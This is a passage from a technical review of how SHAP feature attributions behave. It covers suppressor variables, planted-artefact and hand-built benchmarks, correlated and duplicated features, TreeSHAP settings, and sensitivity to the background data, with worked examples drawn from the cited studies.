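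Grouping the cells helped. The two copies have a total of 2 in all three networks, and the same logic applies to neighbouring cells that are nearly copies. Krell and colleagues tried square blocks of up to 8 × 8 cells, using only four of the ten networks to save computing time. Agreement with the reference answer rose substantially from single cells to 2 × 2 blocks, and tended to rise more where the correlation was stronger. However, grouping makes the map coarser, and it can also change the conclusion. In earlier work on FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, they found that explanations at different scales could support opposite conclusions about the model's behaviour.

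When the ten networks' explanations agreed with one another, they also tended to agree with the reference answer. When no reference answer exists, evaluators could therefore retrain a model a few times and treat disagreement among the explanations as a warning sign. This would not catch a mistake that all the retrained models share.

### Features that cancel noise

Some features, which statisticians call suppressor variables, help a model even though they have no relation to the outcome on their own. For example, part of the background in a photograph may show how bright the lighting was. A network can use this to correct the brightness of the object it has to recognize, even if the lighting is unrelated to what the object is.

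Suppose a model predicts a signal s from x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where n is noise, and s and n are independent and standard normal. x₂ alone contains no information about s, but f = x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly, so a good model has to use x₂. If s = 1 and n = 2, the input is (3, 2).

| Value function | Nothing known | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | Both known | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
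| Marginal | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

Both forms of SHAP give credit to the suppressor. This is not proxy credit, since the model really does use x₂.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, count any such credit as an error. They hold that a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, and they built image benchmarks on that definition. Each image contains one or two four-block shapes, each a T or an L, on a noisy background. The network classifies the image by its shapes, and the reference answer is the set of pixels the shapes occupy. In some datasets each background pixel is independent noise. In others the researchers smoothed the noise, so the pixels around a shape correlate with those underneath it and become suppressors.

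They tested sixteen attribution methods, including KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, and replaced missing pixels with zero in all of them. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP approximate SHAP values quickly for neural networks by using the network's internal structure instead of sampling coalitions. These two and Shapley value sampling scored similarly in most settings. Most methods assigned more importance outside the shapes when the background was smooth than when it was independent noise. With smooth backgrounds, an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network outperformed nearly all the methods on two of the four tasks.

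Suppressors are a plausible cause of the decline, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes in each dataset until the classifiers were accurate enough. In the task with randomly placed shapes, where the decline was clearest, the shapes had a weight of 0.575 against independent noise and 0.375 against smooth noise. Fainter shapes alone might have lowered the scores. As the researchers acknowledge, this task also gives the edge filter an advantage because the shapes were still easy to see.

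How to interpret a low score depends on what the reader wants to know. A doctor who assumes that the highlighted pixels of a scan show where a disease is could be badly misled by a suppressor. But an engineer who wants to know which pixels the network uses should see the suppressor in the explanation, and a method that scored perfectly on this benchmark would leave it out.

### Planted features and hand-built networks

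Another way to get a reference answer is to alter real images so that a network has to rely on a known region. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned labels to photographs of similar bird species, so that the birds gave no information about the label. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred border, to every image with a positive label. A network could do better than chance only by detecting the artefact.

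Researchers trained 100 networks and kept the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. In those networks, nearly all the attribution should have fallen within the region the artefact could affect. When that region covered 40% of the image, GradientSHAP, with the whole test set as background data, put 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with the 40% expected by chance. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but its success varied with the type of artefact. It assigned less attribution to watermarks in smaller type, which a person looking through the images is most likely to miss.

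The expected share of nearly 100% is somewhat too strict, because high accuracy shows that the artefact determines which class the network predicts, whereas SHAP divides up the network's score. If a watermark moves the score by 5 and the colour of the feathers moves it by 1 in either direction, the network will classify every image correctly, but a faithful explanation will still attribute part of the score to the feathers.

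In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept a proportion r of the original labels, so that the birds were informative again. They calculated that the artefact should then get at least 1.5 − r of the credit if the classifier is perfect, or 80% when r = 0.7. The credit SHAP gave to watermarks fell clearly as r rose, but its credit for the other artefacts did not. This mismatch is hard to interpret because the calculation uses a different kind of Shapley value. It divides up the classifier's accuracy on the whole dataset and treats unknown pixels as conditional on the known ones, while GradientSHAP divides up a single prediction and takes missing pixels from the background data.

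Two years later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, objected that a trained network may not use the features that the researchers planted. They showed a network that classified its training data perfectly using only objects near the edge of the image, although the researchers had also planted informative objects in the centre. A faithful explanation would have ignored the centre and therefore scored badly. The ten-network experiments by Krell and colleagues have since confirmed that networks trained on the same data can learn to use different features. The objection weakens the bird experiments less, because Zhou and colleagues required only that the credit stay inside the region. An explanation of a network that used just one corner of a watermark could still have passed.

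Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by setting a network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of several predetermined colours and identifies the most common colour. Each pixel of the target colour raises the target's score, each pixel of a rival colour lowers it, and all pixels of one colour count equally. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels well when the researchers ignored the sign of the attributions. When they scored positive and negative pixels separately, it scored below their pass mark of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for both. It gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

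If the background data contained only colours that the network was built for, exact marginal SHAP values would not be negative for a target-coloured pixel. Replacing that pixel with another of those colours can only lower the target's score, whichever other pixels are known. The sign errors therefore look like estimation error in DeepSHAP and are no reason to distrust the signs from a converged KernelSHAP run or from TreeSHAP.

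The same network shows how much a correct attribution can depend on the replacement value. Integrated Gradients, a related method that measures from a single reference image, passed the test when that image had the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when it was pure black.

### Correlation slows conditional SHAP

Chen and colleagues also chose their model's weights in a small 2020 simulation. The model is f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the features are normally distributed with mean zero, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The model and the correlations are known exactly, so any variation between repeated estimates comes from sampling coalitions.

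When the features were independent, conditional SHAP gave them credits of 1, 2 and 3 in every run. When x₂ and x₃ were correlated, their credits moved closer together and the estimates varied between runs. The standard deviation over 20 runs shrank more slowly when the correlation was stronger.

The contribution of x₂ shows why. If ρ is the correlation between x₂ and x₃, then x₂ adds 2 + 3ρ to the expected output if it becomes known before x₃, and 2 − 2ρ if it becomes known after. Its SHAP value is the average, 2 + ½ρ. With ρ = 0.8, the two contributions are 4.4 and 0.4, and averaging over 100 random orderings typically gives an error of about 0.2 on a correct value of 2.4. With ρ = 0.1, the contributions are 2.3 and 1.8, and the typical error is 0.025. Marginal SHAP has no such error for this model, since x₂ adds exactly 2 in every ordering.

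An analyst with real data would also have to estimate the correlations, which would add an error that this simulation leaves out. Marginal SHAP can also have sampling error. Krell and colleagues found that, for their 460 cells, KernelSHAP's results still changed from run to run with 5,000 model evaluations and became stable only at 10,000. The SHAP library's default for that many features would be 2,968.

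A larger simulation by Chen and colleagues used a different reference answer, the true causes of the outcome. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal SHAP, because a true cause that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through a correlated gene that the lasso had kept.

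This supports conditional SHAP for a biologist looking for causes, but using marginal SHAP with an elastic net was simpler and recovered a similar number of genes. An elastic net is a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting it took seconds, while computing the matrices for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop.

### From grids and images to tables

One clear failure in a simulation refutes the claim that a method works for every model of a certain kind. Zhang and colleagues use their hand-built network this way, and do not claim that a method that passes is safe elsewhere. Simulations also help separate causes, because the researcher can add training data or strengthen a correlation while keeping everything else fixed. The size of an effect found in a simulation is much less likely to hold in other settings.

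In the grid experiment, spread increased most sharply when nearly all 460 cells had correlations above 0.9 with one another. A table of loan applicants may contain a few pairs of features that are this strongly correlated, such as loan amount and monthly payment, but it is unlikely to have such high correlations throughout. The simulated target also had no interactions between cells, so the experiment was unlikely to produce the failures of marginal SHAP described in the previous section. Those failures require a model that responds to combinations of features, such as the one that adds 100 when two features differ by more than 3.

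Simulating features from a normal distribution makes conditional SHAP look easier than it is, because correlations then describe all the dependence between features, and a short formula gives the expected value of any feature from any others. Real tables also contain categories, counts and fields that strictly determine one another, like age and life stage in the earlier loan example, and no such formula covers them. The simulated table from Koenen and Wright includes a yes-or-no feature and one with a flat distribution, but it draws each feature independently, so it can show the effect of the choice of reference value but not the effect of correlation.

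How well grouping works also depends on the data. Neighbouring cells of a map measure the same thing in almost the same place, so summing their attributions loses little information. Income and age may be correlated without being interchangeable, so the analyst has to decide how strong a correlation justifies a group, a threshold that Krell and colleagues call subjective. Most of these experiments used neural networks and a few used linear models, whereas many analysts of tabular data use tree models, for which TreeSHAP computes exact values.

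The designs of these simulations are easier to transfer than their results. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers first train a model that must rely on known features and check that their chosen method finds them. An analyst can adapt the gene simulation to do this for tabular data. The analyst keeps the real columns, generates an artificial outcome from a few of them, trains the usual type of model with several random seeds, and checks which columns receive high SHAP values. This test preserves the correlations between the real columns, although the artificial outcome may still be simpler than the real one.

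## What has been measured on real datasets

Real datasets have no known correct explanation to compare SHAP values against, so researchers usually measure bias by changing something that should matter little, such as duplicating a column or retraining with another random seed, and recording how much the SHAP values change. These differences can come from the explanation method or from the model, and few of the studies separate the two.

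### Copied columns in a malware detector

Mohseni and colleagues followed their four lemmas with experiments on three public datasets of Windows program files, EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. The features describe a file without running it, and include how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look (byte entropy), the text strings in the file, and the functions it imports. The six detectors were boosted decision trees built with LightGBM or XGBoost. All of them separated malicious from harmless files well, with AUCs from 0.953 to 0.996 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

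For EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the researchers averaged the absolute correlations between each pair of feature groups. Byte frequencies, byte entropy and strings formed a cluster in both datasets, more strongly in BODMAS. For EMBER-2024, they instead reported interaction information, the information two groups together provide about the outcome beyond what each provides alone. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were among the file's headers, data directories, imports and digital signature. They concluded that redundancy in EMBER-2018 and BODMAS undermines conditional SHAP, while synergy in EMBER-2024 undermines marginal SHAP.

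The contrast may come from the choice of measure, since Mohseni and colleagues did not report the same one for all three datasets. Synergy also does not imply that features depend on each other. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is whether they differ, each coin alone gives no information about the outcome, but the two together give one bit. The coins are independent, so marginal SHAP would create only combinations that really occur. The 0.20 bits show that the outcome depends on combinations of features, which is a reason to care about unrealistic inputs but not evidence that marginal SHAP creates them. Mohseni and colleagues report SHAP results only for EMBER-2018, so neither of the other datasets has a measured attribution error.

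In a test on EMBER-2018, 20 features were each given one exact copy. In the LightGBM detector, the total attribution of the original features fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the 50% predicted by the lemma on redundant features. The copies received 2.262. When the number of copies was increased from 0 to 100, the average loss was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost, but the median for XGBoost was 28.9%. Some groups of features in the XGBoost detector lost more than 80% of their attribution, while others briefly gained some.

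Mohseni and colleagues say they held the detectors fixed so that only the explanation could change, but their results do not fit that description. Trees grown before the copies existed cannot use them, so both TreeSHAP settings would give the copies exactly zero. Exact conditional SHAP would give the copies the same credit as the originals, because knowing either column reveals the other. Instead, the copies got about 10% more credit than the originals. The researchers' explanation also suggests that they retrained the detectors. They attribute the results to how LightGBM distributes splits among copies and how XGBoost breaks ties, both of which happen while the trees are being grown. They do not state which TreeSHAP setting they used.

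If the trees were refitted, the 49.5% could come from a change in the model. Identical columns are equally useful at every split, so if each gets about half of the splits, the new model will rely on each about half as much, and marginal SHAP values will correctly reflect that. The lemma also predicts half, so the pairwise result does not show whether the explanation is biased or the model changed.

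In the sweep, the lemma predicts a loss of 90% with nine copies of a feature, but LightGBM's losses settled between 40% and 50%. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the trees make little use of additional copies, so there are effectively only two. But the lemma is a criticism of conditional SHAP precisely because copies get equal credit whether or not the model uses them. Marginal SHAP, applied to refitted models, would instead give credit that depends on which copies enter the trees.

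The experiment is still a useful warning that an analyst who sees a low value for byte entropy may conclude that entropy matters little to the detector, when the credit has gone to a near-copy. In the pairwise test, adding each copy's credit to its original's gives a total of 4.32, within 6% of the starting value. To test the explanation alone, one would keep the original trees, append the copies as columns the trees ignore, and compute marginal and conditional SHAP separately.

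### Retraining on naturally correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) directly studied the effect of refitting in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, using marginal SHAP throughout. In gradient boosting, each tree fits the error left by the previous trees. Caraker et al. argue that when the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, the remaining error gives that feature a slight advantage in later trees, so an almost arbitrary first choice can grow into a large difference in credit between the two.

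One dataset researchers have used to test SHAP contains 30 measurements of cells from breast biopsies. Radius, perimeter and area are nearly interchangeable, and 21 of the 435 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9. The researchers repeated a common workflow 50 times on the same data split: train 30 models with different settings, keep the most accurate one, and rank its features by average absolute SHAP value. The rankings from different runs had an average Spearman correlation of 0.376, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models before ranking raised the correlation to 0.925.

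In their simulations, the same workflow scored 0.952 even when features within a group had a correlation of 0.95. However, shuffling features within a group barely changes this score. The simulated data had ten groups of five features, and the groups mostly differed in importance. If the order of the groups stays fixed and the order within each group is random, the expected Spearman correlation is still 0.99. The biopsy data have no such built-in order. They also have no uncorrelated version for comparison, so some of the instability may come from differences in the winning models' settings that are unrelated to correlation.

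SHAP feature rankings were more consistent on a much larger medical dataset. In *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, Kropiunig and Sørensen (2025) trained XGBoost to predict age from 179 brain-scan measurements per person, using data from 39,625 people in the UK Biobank. They split the people into four parts, trained a model on each, and compared the models' feature rankings using a weighted form of Kendall's rank correlation. The correlations were 0.79 to 0.81 for KernelSHAP and 0.95 to 0.98 for conditional SHAP.

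Most of the advantage of conditional SHAP could come from grouping the features, because the two methods did not rank the same things. To make conditional SHAP feasible, Kropiunig and Sørensen combined the 179 features into 16 groups, such as the ventricles and the frontal lobe, and groups are easier to rank consistently. In their results for SAGE, a related method that divides up a model's accuracy instead of a single prediction, rankings agreed at 0.72 to 0.77 for single features and 0.84 to 0.92 for groups.

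Changing the model's learning rate or tree depth mattered less than changing the people. KernelSHAP rankings then agreed at 0.94 or more.

SHAP feature rankings can be stable even when some features are highly correlated. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026), an XGBoost model predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. It uses 13 features of the student's earlier work, two of which have a correlation of 0.92 in the larger of two datasets. Rankings from different data splits, random seeds and TreeSHAP settings had Spearman correlations of 0.989 to 1.000. With 13 features, swapping two separate pairs of adjacent features in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.989.

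The model had few features and a lot of data, about 2.6 million answers in one dataset and 241,000 in the other. Correlated features can also differ so much in importance that moving some credit between them doesn't change their order. The rankings use importance averaged over many students, so the explanations for one student could still differ considerably.

### The same model under two TreeSHAP settings

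If explanations change when a model is refitted, each may still be accurate for the model it explains. A stricter test is to keep the function fixed and see whether its explanation changes. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that tree-path-dependent TreeSHAP can fail this test.

They consider a function of two features that outputs 2.03 if x₂ is negative. If x₂ is positive, it outputs 1 for negative x₁ and 2 for positive x₁. One tree splits on x₂ first and another on x₁ first, but they give identical outputs. The two features are moderately dependent, and both are negative in 33% of the training rows. In 27% only x₁ is negative, in 1% only x₂ is, and in 39% neither is. For an input with negative x₁ and positive x₂, the output is 1 and the average is 1.74, so the SHAP values have to add up to −0.74. These proportions give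 the following values. (The conditional row assumes that only the signs of the features carry information about each other.)

| Method | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x₂ first | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x₁ first | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
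| Conditional, either tree | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

The path-dependent setting reverses the ranking although the function is the same. As the table shows, when the known feature is at the top of the tree, the row counts below it reflect the dependence and give the conditional value. When the known feature is lower down, the split on the missing feature above it is weighted by that feature's overall proportions, which gives the marginal value. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the "path dependency problem". Each tree therefore mixes the two value functions, and its SHAP values can lie well outside the range between the marginal and conditional ones. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that standard splitting criteria rate the two trees almost equally, so a small change in the training data could determine which tree an analyst gets.

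SHAP's path-dependent and interventional settings ranked features very differently in a test on invented data, but the test did not explain why. In *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, Wang, Mao and colleagues predicted which employees would leave, using a public dataset created by IBM's data scientists, with 1,470 rows and 52 features. Satisfaction with the work environment ranked 27th under the path-dependent setting and 3rd under the interventional one. The two top-ten lists had only overtime and age in common.

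Wang and colleagues say that correlation caused the path-dependent setting to move credit from environment satisfaction to three job roles. But the correlations they report between low satisfaction and those roles are practically zero, between 0.011 and 0.014. The job role columns do depend strictly on one another, since each employee has one role, and other pairs of features have correlations as high as 0.95. Either could have contributed to the shift, but Wang and colleagues did not test them.

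The stated reason for preferring the interventional setting is that it agrees better with permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy drops when one column is shuffled. The difference is small. The interventional setting shares four of its top ten features with permutation importance, and the path-dependent setting shares three. Permutation importance is also a doubtful reference when features are correlated. Monthly income and job level have a correlation of 0.95, so the model can still use one when the other is shuffled, and neither appears in the permutation top ten. Employee number does appear there, although it is presumably just an identifier.

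### Loans, genes and fairness audits

The two applied cases from Chen and colleagues show why a method can do well on one dataset and badly on another. In the loan case, the model was a logistic regression trained on LendingClub data. Because it is linear on the log-odds scale they used, marginal SHAP was bound to lower the predicted risk faster than conditional SHAP, and the test could only show how much faster. The difference was large, but their method may have exaggerated it by calculating conditional SHAP as if all features were normally distributed, when the loan data include counts such as the number of open accounts. Replacing features with their averages also falls short of useful advice for applicants, since one of the features was age, which they can't change.

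In the gene case, both methods did better than a random ordering, which would find one true gene in every 25. Marginal SHAP did worse than conditional SHAP because it gave no credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. As with the copied malware columns, the attribution could describe the model accurately but mislead readers about the signal in the data.

Demographic parity requires a model to make favourable decisions at the same rate for every group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that the SHAP values of the protected attribute provide an exact test of demographic parity for linear models with independent features, and gives a counterexample for dependent features. For instance, a lender that approves loans on income alone will approve fewer people from a poorer group, yet marginal SHAP assigns group membership a value of zero.

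An auditor could instead check whether SHAP gives credit to known proxies. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this can be no better than chance if a proxy is strongly correlated with a harmless feature of similar importance, because retraining the same model with another random seed can reverse their order. The paper infers that the audit's result depends on the seed and not on how much the model actually relies on the protected attribute. That inference is too strong for marginal SHAP, because the seed can change which feature the model actually uses. An audit may then be correct about the deployed model but provide little evidence about the next model the lender trains. The theorem also does not estimate how often real proxies meet its conditions.

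Popoola and Sheppard (2026) surveyed more than 300 publications for *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They conclude that no explanation computed after training can certify that a model reasons fairly, because whether it does depends on causal assumptions that observed data cannot settle.

### Kinds of dependence and sizes of error

| Data | Dependence | What the researchers changed | Result |
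|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER-2018 malware | Exact copies of 20 features | Added the copies, probably retrained | Originals lost 49.5% of their credit |
| Breast biopsies | 21 of 435 pairs above 0.9 | Random seed and model settings | Rank correlation 0.376 |
| UK Biobank brain scans | Related brain measurements | The people in the training data | Rank correlation 0.79–0.81 (KernelSHAP) |
| Student answers | Highest correlation 0.92 | Data split, seed, TreeSHAP setting | Rank correlation 0.989–1.000 |
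| IBM employees (fictional) | Pairs up to 0.95, exclusive job roles | TreeSHAP setting only | Two features shared between top tens |

The results in the table are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the datasets by severity. They do show that a dataset's highest correlation is a poor predictor of how unstable its explanations will be. The student data and the biopsy data both contain correlations above 0.9, but the rankings barely changed in one and changed almost completely in the other.

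Redundancy caused the clearest changes, most of which probably reflect changes in the model. Only the IBM comparison in the table showed a large difference while the model certainly stayed the same, and the cause of that difference is unknown. For proxies, the direction of the error is well established, as with the credit that conditional SHAP gave to body mass index in the mortality model. How much credit a proxy gets varies with the strength of its correlations and the importance of the features it stands in for. For synergy, the EMBER-2024 experiments measured the dependence but not its effect on any SHAP value.

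## What happens when the background data change

SHAP values depend on the background data even when a model has no interactions and no correlated features. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a model that adds up four numbers. For the input (1, 2, 3, 4), the model outputs 10. With a single row of zeros as the background, the SHAP values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The paper then replaces the zeros with 100 rows of random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. The middle row of the table gives the exact SHAP values for that distribution.

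| Background | φ₀ | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ | φ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row of zeros | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Uniform on 0 to 10, exact | 20 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Uniform on 0 to 10, 100 random rows | 20.36 | −3.85 | −3.23 | −2.34 | −0.93 |

Changing the background from zeros to random numbers flips the sign of every SHAP value and reverses their ranking by absolute value, so x₄ goes from largest to smallest. Both explanations are correct, because all four inputs are above zero and below 5, the average of the random numbers.

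### A different population or a different sample

Replacing the background of zeros with the uniform distribution moves every SHAP value by 5. Adding more rows would not undo this, because the values are now measured against a different background distribution. Using 100 rows to represent the uniform distribution moves the values by at most another 0.34. This second change is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of rows grows.

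Both effects have simple formulas if the model is linear, f(x) = c + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Learning feature i then changes the expected output by the same amount in every ordering, so its marginal SHAP value is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the feature's average in the background. A new population with average mᵢ′ changes φᵢ by wᵢ × (mᵢ − mᵢ′), which in the example is 1 × (0 − 5) = −5. If the background is a random sample of n rows, mᵢ varies from sample to sample. The typical size of its error, called the standard error, is sdᵢ/√n, where sdᵢ is the feature's standard deviation in the population. Multiplying by the weight gives

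standard error of φᵢ = |wᵢ| × sdᵢ / √n

Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of 10/√12, or about 2.89, so the mean of 100 rows has a standard error of about 0.29. The errors in the table are 0.15, 0.23, 0.34 and 0.07, which is about the size we would expect. The shift of 5 is about 17 times the standard error.

The noise is more likely to change a ranking when the SHAP values are close together. The exact values for x₁ and x₂ differ by 1. Fewer than one in a hundred samples of 100 rows would put them in the wrong order, but about one in five samples of 10 rows would.

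In a linear model, the sampling error is also the same for every input explained with the same background. If a background sample of loan applicants is older on average than the population, the SHAP value of age is off by the same amount for everyone, and averaging over thousands of applicants doesn't remove the error. But the difference between two applicants' SHAP values for age has no sampling error if both explanations use the same background sample.

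*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) provides a check of the formula on a slightly harder model, f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, with independent standard normal features. The model is still a sum, so the formula holds with the standard deviation of each term in place of |wᵢ| × sdᵢ. For 101 background rows, it predicts standard errors of 0.24 for x₁ and 0.10 for x₂, which are 13.0% and 12.4% of the features' average absolute SHAP values. Over 1,000 random samples of 101 rows, Hentschel measured 13.5% and 12.6%. These figures are for SHAP values averaged over a large set of inputs, so they also confirm that averaging over inputs does not remove the noise.

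*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives a version of the formula for any model. A marginal SHAP value is the average of the values computed against each background row separately, so its standard error is the standard deviation of those single-row values divided by √n, where n is the number of background rows. An analyst can estimate this from one background sample.

The noise can be large in a model with interactions. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour, made by a tree model with five features. With 100 background rows, the hour of day had a SHAP value of −10 (95% confidence interval −36 to 15). With the full test set as the background, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1, so the 100-row estimate almost certainly had the wrong sign. At the time, the official KernelSHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100 rows.

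Using more background rows did not solve another problem with this explanation. When the prediction was compared with one background row at a time, the hour of day had the largest attribution of the five features more than 60% of the time. But its attribution was positive against some rows and negative against others, so the average was about 3. Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that the hour hardly mattered.

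### Redrawing the background on real data

In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 measurements, using intensive-care records from the public MIMIC-III database. They explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions with DeepSHAP, using 100 random backgrounds of each size from 100 to 1,000 rows. DeepSHAP doesn't sample coalitions and the network stayed the same, so the differences between runs came from the background rows.

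According to the formula, the variance (the square of the standard error) should fall tenfold between 100 and 1,000 rows. Summed over all 21 measurements, it fell about thirteenfold, and the drop for individual measurements ranged from fivefold for heart rate to almost twenty-three-fold for sodium. For age, the published totals imply a typical standard deviation per patient of 0.11 with 100 rows and 0.03 with 1,000. An error of 0.11 is substantial because these figures are on a probability scale from 0 to 1, and only 8.8% of the admissions in the data ended in death.

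Yuan and colleagues also ranked the measurements by their total absolute SHAP value over all admissions and split each ranking into quarters. They compared two rankings by dividing the number of measurements that both placed in a given quarter by the number that either placed there. The average score rose from 0.868 with 100 background rows to 0.924 with 1,000. A stricter score, based on how many neighbouring measurements keep their exact order, rose from 0.432 to 0.644. Adding up SHAP values over thousands of patients did not make the order stable, as one would expect if the values all share the noise of one background sample.

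The middle quarters of the ranking scored lower than the top and bottom ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP is better at ranking the most and least important features than those in between. Part of this pattern may come from the scoring, because a feature can move up or down out of a middle quarter but in only one direction out of the top or bottom quarter.

Redrawing the background had a smaller effect on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Hentschel kept the network, the 540 test images and the sample of coalitions fixed, and drew a new set of 100 background images 1,000 times. The SHAP values typically varied by about 10% of their usual size. Pairs of runs had an average rank correlation of 0.96 and shared about nine of their ten most important pixels.

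An explanation's sensitivity to the background data may also depend on the method. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) compared six methods on four time-series datasets, redrawing the background ten times. KernelSHAP's results changed the most, while methods that combine measurements into groups or time segments were generally more stable. However, the paper explained only one case per dataset, so the methods could easily rank differently on other inputs.

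### Several explanations for one prediction

Hwang and colleagues call it "explanation multiplicity" when rerunning the same method on the same input gives a substantially different explanation. To measure how much of the disagreement comes from the explainer and how much from retraining the model, they used one random seed for training and another for the background sample, and changed one while holding the other fixed. Each comparison used five runs, and each background had 100 rows.

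The tests covered several kinds of model on four datasets. The figures here are for KernelSHAP applied to an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. When only the explainer's seed changed, two runs disagreed about the three most important features in 24% of comparisons for census income data, 28% for German Credit, 30% for Diabetes and 49% for Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers. On Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature also differed in 42.9% of comparisons. For two thirds of the 9,000 test cases in that dataset, the five runs did not all put the same feature first.

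The explainer's seed did not fully control which coalitions KernelSHAP sampled, so sampling may have caused some of the disagreement. But three of the datasets have at most ten features, and KernelSHAP had a large enough budget to evaluate all of their coalitions (at most 1,024 per dataset). On those datasets, the disagreement must have come from the background rows.

German Credit has 16 features, which form 65,536 coalitions, and KernelSHAP could evaluate at most 1,024 of them. Hwang and colleagues also ran it with all 790 training rows as the background, which eliminated background sampling. The runs for two neural networks still disagreed about the top three features in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons. On Diabetes, where the budget covered every coalition, using all the training rows reduced the disagreement to almost zero. Coalition sampling alone can therefore change a ranking, and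 adding background rows doesn't prevent this.

On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, and on the two large ones it changed them less. Models trained on a few hundred rows are likely to differ more from one another. Background samples from a small training set also differ less, because each contains a large share of the rows. In Diabetes, 100 rows are almost a third of the 313 training rows, and sampling that share without replacement lowers the standard error by about 17%.

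On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%. According to the formula, sixteen times as many rows should reduce the standard error to a quarter. Disagreement fell proportionally less than that, and rankings can keep changing as long as the noise is larger than the gaps between features.

Hwang and colleagues also measured the distance between the two sets of SHAP values, and by that measure almost every pair of runs looked stable. They call this an illusion of stability, but their two thresholds are not equally strict. A distance counted as large only if it exceeded the typical distance between two random ways of dividing up the credit, whereas replacing just one of the top three features was enough to exceed the other threshold. The changes in ranking are real, but many may come from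 small differences in SHAP values between features.

Their opening example is a loan applicant to whom the model assigns a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Two runs gave this applicant completely different top-three features. Across five runs, the SHAP value of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from 2nd to 11th. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, confident predictions sometimes had less stable rankings than uncertain ones.

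Conditional SHAP also varied between runs in a small experiment on Diabetes. With the FT-Transformer fixed, the leading feature differed in 5.2% of comparisons for conditional SHAP and 7.1% for marginal SHAP. The two methods used different kinds and amounts of sampling, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the value functions.

Disagreement was much greater on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, where KernelSHAP kept only ten features per explanation. Two runs typically shared about five of their ten features. Both the background and the coalitions changed between runs, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

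### A background fixes a comparison

A larger background sample gives more precise SHAP values, but someone still has to choose the population to sample from. Merrick and Taly argue that this choice is part of the question the explanation answers. SHAP values explain why the model's output for one input differs from its outputs for the background rows, so they answer questions like "why this applicant and not those?" Kumar and colleagues cite social science research that found people explain events to one another through similar contrasts.

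If the background is a single row, swapping it with the input reverses the sign of every marginal SHAP value. In the product model f = x₁·x₂, the input (4, 3) had SHAP values of 4 and 6 against the background row (2, 1), so the input (2, 1) has values of −4 and −6 against the background row (4, 3).

Merrick and Taly show how changing the background data affects a real explanation. Their model predicts whether a LendingClub borrower will default, and they assume the lender accepts the safest 15% of applications. One rejected applicant has a high income and a predicted default risk of 0.28.

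| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

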